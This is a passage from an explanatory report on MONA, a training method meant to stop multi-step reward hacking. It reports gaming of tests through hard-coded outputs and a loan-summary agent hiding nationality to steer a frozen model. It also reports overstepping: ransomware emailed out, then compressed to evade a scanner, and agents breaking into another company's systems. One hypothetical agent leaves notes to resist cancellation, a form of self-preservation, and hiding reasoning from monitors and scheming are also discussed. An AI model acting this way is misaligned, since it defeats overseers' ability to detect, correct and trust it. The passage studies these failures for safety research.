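Good approval feedback also takes money and time to collect. MONA saves some computation by ignoring later rewards, but Lindner agreed that the expense of approval probably outweighs this saving.

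Other methods also give up some reward for safety. Quantilization, which Jessica Taylor proposed, aims for a fairly good return, such as the 90th percentile of some range of behaviour, instead of the maximum. Designers must choose a percentile high enough to be useful but low enough to exclude hacks, much as they must choose a horizon for MONA. Filan guessed that quantilization would perform better than MONA and be harder to set up. Lindner thought neither was clearly better in theory and wanted an experimental comparison.

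### When to use it

Farquhar and colleagues advised against training the systems of 2025 with MONA, because they thought developers could still detect and patch most reward hacks. They recommended better monitoring first, and expected MONA to become necessary, though not sufficient, once patching no longer worked.

The MONA paper illustrates the limits of monitoring with an agent that earns money by using a computer. The agent discovers that it can email people ransomware, which locks their files until they pay. A basic scanner catches the code. If developers then use ordinary RL to penalize the agent when the scanner detects ransomware, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. A MONA agent would have no reason to do this, because compressing the code earns no extra approval, even from an overseer who has never considered the trick. This argument assumes that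 compressing and sending are separate steps. If the agent did both in one step, the penalty would apply to that step, and MONA could also teach the agent to evade the scanner.

The researchers made an exception for developers who can't tolerate even rare hidden failures and don't trust their monitor to catch them all. They compared training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. They also warned against optimizing over the full episode when a monitor's verdict is used as a reward, unless the developer can accept that the agent may learn to hide its reasoning.

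Part of the case for waiting has since weakened. In the discussion under the post, Shah gave the lack of serious reward hacking at the time as a reason not to use MONA. Agents used many deliberate exploits on the long software tasks of 2026, and agents broke into another company's systems during an evaluation. But people discovered these cases, and the researchers preferred monitoring mainly because people could still detect the hacks. Evidence that monitors were missing serious multi-step hacks would be a stronger reason to switch to MONA.

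Lindner was also somewhat more optimistic about near-term use when he spoke to Filan in 2025. He thought it plausible that MONA would improve the actual performance of current systems, as it had in the experiments, and he wanted to see it tested on agents that people were trying to make useful. By then, Shah had said that the core team had moved on and hoped others would continue the work on MONA.

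In his 2026 gridworld trials with learned approval, Heath trained one classifier to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour and another to predict whether it would lead to the hack. He used the difference between their predictions as the reward. This design requires labelled examples of the hack, so it doesn't test the situation Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA for, in which the overseer cannot recognize the hack.

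## Where judging steps in advance can fail

MONA prevents a multi-step hack only if the overseer doesn't prefer the steps that prepare for it. This condition can fail if a step is too large to judge, if the overseer's forecast is wrong, or if approval depends on what the agent later achieves. Even when the condition holds, the agent may have learned goals that its training did not reward.

### Hacks that fit in one step

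MONA does nothing to discourage a hack that begins and ends within one step, so its protection depends on the size of the steps. Farquhar and colleagues note that most environments have a natural step, such as one turn of dialogue or one request to a web server. They advise designers to shrink the step to the largest unit they can evaluate accurately, and to keep it safely below the size at which the agent could do something unacceptably dangerous within it. A safe step could still be long for a weak agent, but it might have to be very short for a strongly superhuman one, and designers might not know the safe length.

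Lindner gave Filan a similar rule, that designers should choose the largest step in which the model can't cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people couldn't recover from. He expected them to estimate this size partly by working out what harm an agent could do in a given time, and partly by testing how well their oversight works over different lengths of time. Improvements in assisted evaluation would allow longer steps. But Filan pointed out that some bad behaviour, such as sycophancy, takes very little time.

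Short steps also make forecasting harder. If an agent works for ten hours, the overseer gives 10 approvals with one-hour steps and 600 with one-minute steps. A minute of work is easier to inspect than an hour, but the overseer must still forecast how it will affect the rest of the ten hours. For example, the overseer can easily see that a click opens a spreadsheet but will find it hard to judge how much that click helps with the task.

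In their post, Farquhar and colleagues give several reasons to prefer single-step hacks to multi-step ones. A single action gives the agent fewer ways to undermine the evaluation. Rewarding outcomes over a long period also strengthens the incentive to pursue instrumental subgoals, such as acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown, which are useful for almost any goal. Single-step hacks are also more likely than multi-step ones to result in useless behaviour.

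The hard-coded test outputs in the coding task fit this argument. The long chain of conditions was easy to see in the code, and a length penalty removed the incentive to write it. Lindner told Filan that the hack was more common under ordinary RL than under MONA, although he didn't know why. This hack was easy to catch, though, because a reviewer had to read only one function, and a capable agent could hide much more in an hour of work.

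Commenters under the post suggested that an agent might learn actions that impress the judge but don't help with the task. The authors replied that scores on the intended objective rose during MONA training in both language-model tasks. The loan task is the better evidence, because the prompt in the coding task told the agent, but not the grader, to program badly. However, the last step in both tasks also had a reward based on the test results or the loan labels rather than a judge's opinion. The experiments therefore don't show how an agent trained on approval alone would develop.

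### When the forecast is wrong

In the folder example, the agent can sort the files carefully (A) or leave itself an answer key (B). With approvals of 0.60 for A and 0.30 for B, MONA trains it to choose A. If the overseer instead gives B an approval of 0.70, B scores 0.06 + 0.70 = 0.76, compared with 0.70 for A. Training then favours leaving the answer key, even though the reward for cheating is never used to train the first step.

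An overseer could forecast 0.70 without approving of cheating. Suppose they expect honest work to earn 0.60 after B, but remember that a quarter of similar folders led to a score of 1.00 and never asked why. Their forecast, averaged over both cases, is then 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 1.00 = 0.70.

A better forecast for A would help. If the overseer correctly valued honest work after A at 0.70, A would score 0.80, and B would win only if the overseer expected a score of 1.00 more than 35% of the time. Ordinary RL has the same 35% threshold, but it applies to how often the agent actually cheats.

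Richard Ngo objected to this kind of training in *Arguments against myopic training* (2020). In his example, as Filan retells it, an AI has to write a book, and a person judges the first paragraph by imagining how the book will continue. The imagined book contains pro-AI propaganda, but the person approves the paragraph anyway, either because the propaganda persuades them or because they notice only that the book will sell. The person has then approved the start of a plan they would reject if they understood it.

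Lindner accepted that the best policy under myopic training could still carry out a bad long-term plan, but he replied that training is much less likely to find such a policy. He thought Ngo's argument started with a model that already plans far ahead and is trying to deceive its overseer, whereas he was asking which small changes training would reinforce in a model that does neither.

Filan was less sure, and made up a case in which small changes are enough to make the method fail. An AI produces chemicals for a person to assess, and one of them is mildly intoxicating. The person foresees feeling good and giving it a thumbs up, takes this as a good sign, and approves of the chemical now. Training then favours slightly stronger versions. Filan called the story very unrealistic, but Lindner had no answer to its logic and said the outcome was leaking into the approval.

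Lindner did see some benefit in judging the chemical beforehand. Someone who watches a simulation of themselves taking it and then approving of it would probably be more suspicious than someone who has already taken it.

Filan concluded that the danger comes from partial understanding. The table applies this to the folder example. The forecast for A is accurate in every case, so A always scores 0.80.

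| What the overseer expects after B | Approval for B | Score for B |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work, because they overlook the answer key | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| A top score, for reasons they don't understand | 1.00 | 1.06 |
| A top score from cheating, which they reject | 0.00 | 0.06 |

An agent trained with MONA learns the hack only when the overseer foresees the high score but not the cheating. Lindner thought this was the least likely case, because he could hardly think of a plausible story in which someone predicts the future well without realizing that the path to it is bad.

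Judging steps in advance may fail when an agent delegates. Filan imagined an agent that hands a task to a computer program, a company or another person. The overseer can correctly predict that the delegate will meet its target without being able to foresee how. Lindner agreed that approving the delegation on this basis amounts to giving the outcome reward early. Designers could forbid an agent to create other optimizers, but Filan thought these would be hard to recognize, since even talking with friends is a little like creating one. Delegation is also already common. In Kimi K2.5, for example, an orchestrator divides its work among sub-agents, and an overseer who approves such a division may have to approve work that nobody has planned yet.

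### When the overseer has no preference

In the coding task, MONA itself did not penalize easy tests, and Lindner mostly credited the grader's unintended bias towards thorough ones. Filan saw a more general problem. If people rewarded preparation for a hack as much as normal work, the result would depend heavily on what the model was most likely to try first.

In the folder example, an approval of 0.64 for B would give both actions a score of 0.70. Training would then have no average effect on the choice, so an agent that started by choosing B half the time would keep doing so, apart from random drift. MONA would still train it to copy the answer key at the second step, because cheating there earns 1.00 and honest work earns 0.60. About half of its episodes would end in the hack. Ordinary RL would also train it to choose B nearly every time.

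Any small extra incentive can break such a tie. Lindner agreed with Filan that a reward for simplicity would probably have led the MONA agent to write trivial tests. Designers could easily add such a reward by accident. For example, the researchers penalized long code, and applying the same penalty to the tests would have favoured short, repetitive ones.

Lindner's main reply was that exact ties are unlikely, because human reviewers would have leanings like the grader's. He also pointed out that both training methods used the same grader, so its leanings can't explain why the model learned the hack only under ordinary RL. But this doesn't show that MONA would have worked without those leanings.

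The loan task comes closer to a real tie, because the monitor gave almost no penalty to either neutral summaries or ones that conveyed nationality through their tone. Lindner said hiding nationality would still be a valid solution under MONA, but nothing in the first step encourages it. The MONA agent didn't learn to do it, which suggests that a tie can be harmless if the starting model rarely prepares the hack in a form it can later use. Hiding a message that the agent must later decode is harder to do by accident than writing an easy test.

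### Six ways to construct approval

An overseer can reduce forecasting errors by using information about what happens after the step, but this can bring back the incentive that MONA removes. Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to construct approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety:

1. The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves, and approves of a step if it would help them.
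2. The overseer predicts how useful the step will be if the agent continues, without seeing what the agent does next.
3. The overseer asks a more powerful predictor for the forecast, such as a prediction market or a research team.
4. The overseer finishes the task, in an accurate simulator or in reality, and uses the resulting reward as approval.
5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator, and the overseer bases the approval on the consequences.
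6. The agent finishes the task in the real environment, and the overseer calculates the approval from the rewards as ordinary RL would.

An overseer who imagines finishing the task alone will reject any plan they couldn't carry out. Farquhar and colleagues consider this very safe but probably too restrictive. They expect it will often be better for the overseer to predict how useful the step will be to the agent, because people can judge some plans that they couldn't execute. They used this second kind of approval in their main experiments.

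A prediction market can lead the overseer to approve of reward hacking. Traders make money by forecasting the reward correctly, whether or not the designers would like the way the agent earns it. In the loan task, traders might notice that a summary hints at nationality and predict a high reward. The overseer would see the high forecast and approve of the summary without learning the reason for the forecast. A research team could explain its forecast, but the overseer would have to trust the team to mention anything objectionable.

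If the agent finishes the task in a perfect simulator, its incentives are similar to those under ordinary RL. An imperfect simulator at least removes the incentive to exploit anything it leaves out. For example, an agent can't learn to mislead a company's auditors in a simulator that has no auditors. If the agent instead finishes the task in the real environment and the overseer uses all the later rewards, MONA is the same as ordinary RL.

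### How a frozen model brought the hack back

Myopic training can still lead to reward hacking when someone other than the agent finishes the task, even though the agent then can't coordinate with its own later behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan task. The agent wrote a summary, a frozen model made the decision, and the reward for that decision served as approval for the summary. The agent quickly learned to convey the applicant's nationality through the tone of its summary, and changing the nationality changed the frozen model's decisions.

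In this dataset, the correct label for every Welsh applicant is "accept", even for one who spends more than they earn. A neutral summary of that applicant might lead the frozen model to reject the application, for a reward of −1, while a more favourable summary might lead it to accept, for a reward of +1. The agent has the applicant's nationality when it writes the summary, so it can learn to describe Welsh applicants more favourably and English ones more harshly. This works even if the frozen model has no access to the code, because a favourable description makes it more likely to accept any applicant.

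The slant can be subtle. In one example, the agent trained with ordinary RL summarized the finances of a Welsh applicant who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. It wrote that she had a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, it wrote that she had very little disposable income and that the low margin needed careful consideration. Both summaries gave the correct income and expenses.

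Letting someone else finish the task therefore prevents only the hacks that this person or model is very unlikely to complete. This was enough in the gridworld, where the one-box policy never pushes in a second box. But in the folder example, an honest person who took over at step 2 might open the answer key, mistake it for a reference file and use it. The approval for B would then include some of the reward for cheating.

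In the discussion under the post by Farquhar and colleagues, a member of the MONA team described incremental steering, a similar method he had thought of earlier. It trains a strong model on the reward that a weaker model earns after the strong one takes a step. He thought this would be better grounded in real outcomes than MONA, but would need more data and might let the strong model manipulate the weaker one into a multi-step hack.

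### The case for using results

Seeing results can also correct mistakes that an overseer would make when judging in advance. Suppose a chatbot tells a customer that a camera works underwater. The customer may be pleased and give the reply a high rating. If they first see a simulation in which the camera fills with water, they will probably rate it much lower. Liang and colleagues propose using such simulations to reduce sycophancy, a single-step hack that MONA does not address.

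Farquhar and colleagues think that, for future superhuman models, it will be safer to keep basing approval on foresight and to address sycophancy with other methods, such as scalable oversight. Their loan experiment shows the risk of using results, because the agent could influence the decision that determined its approval, whereas the chatbot can't affect whether the camera leaks. Hindsight feedback therefore looks much safer when the agent can't affect the result except by doing what the designers want, although it may be hard to establish that for an agent with many tools and hours to use them.

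*ATTNSR* (2026) uses results to reward individual steps of a long task. Its method relies on attention, the mechanism a language model uses to draw on earlier text. After an attempt, the method measures how strongly the final step attended to earlier ones, either directly or through steps in between, and adds reward to the earlier steps accordingly. The total added is

$$B = 0.25\,C\,(R - \bar{R}),$$

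where $R$ is the final reward, $\bar{R}$ is a running average of final rewards, and $C$ measures how clear the attention pattern is, from 0 to 1. If the average is 0.5 and $C$ is 1, a successful attempt adds 0.125 to the earlier steps and a failed one subtracts 0.125.

On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, this raised the success rate of a 7-billion-parameter model from 91.2% to 97.1%. A comparison method that ignored attention and gave larger bonuses to later steps reached 92.3%, so the choice of which steps to reward mattered. The gain on simulated science tasks was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and results on a shopping task were mixed.

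These results are a good argument for outcome-based step rewards when the outcome reliably measures success. When it doesn't, the same method can reward steps that prepare for a hack. If the agent in the folder example copied an answer key at step 2, the final step would probably attend strongly to the key. If there were only two steps, the entire bonus would go to step 1 regardless of attention. *ATTNSR* keeps the final reward and the usual PPO training, so the agent would learn to copy the key even without the bonus.

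### Approval from a trained model

People could not rate every step of a large training run, so developers would probably train a model to give most of the approval. Heath used simple classifiers for this in his gridworld trials, and the best trial showed no hacking but only 11.9% intended behaviour.

That trial lasted only 1,536 training steps, and its average return on the intended objective was −0.363. Under the original rules, an agent that never pushes in a box loses 0.50 over a full episode, and one that succeeds in six moves earns 0.94. If 11.9% of episodes succeeded in six moves and the rest ran out of time, the average would be about −0.33, close to the reported figure. So the agent probably spent most episodes moving around without achieving anything.

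Heath acknowledges that the classifiers may have been too weak to teach the agent anything, including the hack. He also ran most configurations with only one random seed. He thinks that with longer training the agent might become competent or start to hack its reward. A useful comparison would replace the learned approval with random numbers. If that also produced no hacking in 1,536 steps, we could learn nothing about the classifiers from the lack of hacking.

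Developers would also have to decide what to train the approving model on. A commenter on Farquhar and colleagues' post proposed that a strong model suggest actions to a weaker, more trusted model, which would choose among them and gradually learn which suggestions work. One of the authors replied that training the weaker model on the task's results would teach it to accept every suggestion, so it would no longer constrain the strong one. The commenter doubted this, because approving everything would give the strong model no incentive to make useful suggestions.

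Whichever of them is right, training the overseer on results makes its approval depend on outcomes, even if it judges each step in advance. In the folder example, an overseer trained on many past scores might give B a high approval because folders with answer keys usually led to success. It could therefore reward the preparation for a hack without seeing how the current episode ends.

### Why there is no guarantee

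Farquhar and colleagues could not prove that MONA prevents multi-step hacks, even with perfect optimization. One obstacle is that a myopic agent could find a hack by luck, just as it finds the best path in the earlier counterexample with returns of 91 and −91.

A proof would have to assume that such luck is rare. Filan suggested assuming that each reward depends only on the one before it, plus some random change, so that the near future is usually the best guide to what comes after it. For example, suppose the difference between two paths starts at a random value, and each later step adds an independent random change of the same typical size. Over three steps, the correlation with the difference in total return is 0.80 for the first reward alone and 0.96 for the sum of the first two, so looking two steps ahead is usually better than looking one step ahead.

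Under this assumption, the counterexample would be very unlikely, because the difference between its paths jumps from 2 to −20 and then to 200. Lindner liked the suggestion better than anything his team had come up with, but said someone would have to work out the details. The assumption could support the claim that longer horizons usually earn more reward, but a proof about hacks would also need to assume that the overseer rarely prefers the steps that prepare for a hack, which Ngo and Filan dispute.

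### Goals that training did not reward

An agent might also pursue a multi-step hack that its training gave it no incentive to learn. Lindner agreed with Filan that the paper mostly concerns bad behaviour that training rewards, rather than bad behaviour that a model has for other reasons. In their post, Farquhar and colleagues warn that an agent's goals may differ from its reward because of goal misgeneralization. Such an agent could think about its goals and how it works, then choose a single step that commits its future selves to those goals. MONA wouldn't reward this, but training might still select agents that reason this way because they are good at their tasks in other respects.

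Suppose an agent has learned to care about finishing projects, because the steps that earned approval in training usually helped to finish one. While documenting its work, it adds a note that will encourage the agent to keep going if someone later tries to cancel the project. If the note looks like ordinary documentation, the step earns the same approval with or without it, so MONA neither encourages nor discourages writing it.

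The authors don't think this will necessarily happen, but they consider it a reasonable concern, which they attribute largely to discussions such as Ngo's. They also think that variants of reinforcement learning offer finer control over how an agent relates to its future selves than is possible with people.

The attack on Hugging Face gives some reason to take the concern seriously, because some agents risked failing their own tasks to help others. It is unclear whether a shorter optimization horizon would have prevented this.

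Steven Byrnes commented under the post by Farquhar and colleagues that his own earlier article on the same idea, *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, was somewhat sceptical. The title of a later post by Byrnes, *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), makes a broader claim about rewards that depend on behaviour. Scheming means appearing cooperative while secretly pursuing other goals.

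The overseer's approval in MONA also depends on the agent's behaviour, including how it explains itself. Two agents that take the same steps and give the same explanations will get the same approval, even if one would act differently when nobody was judging it.
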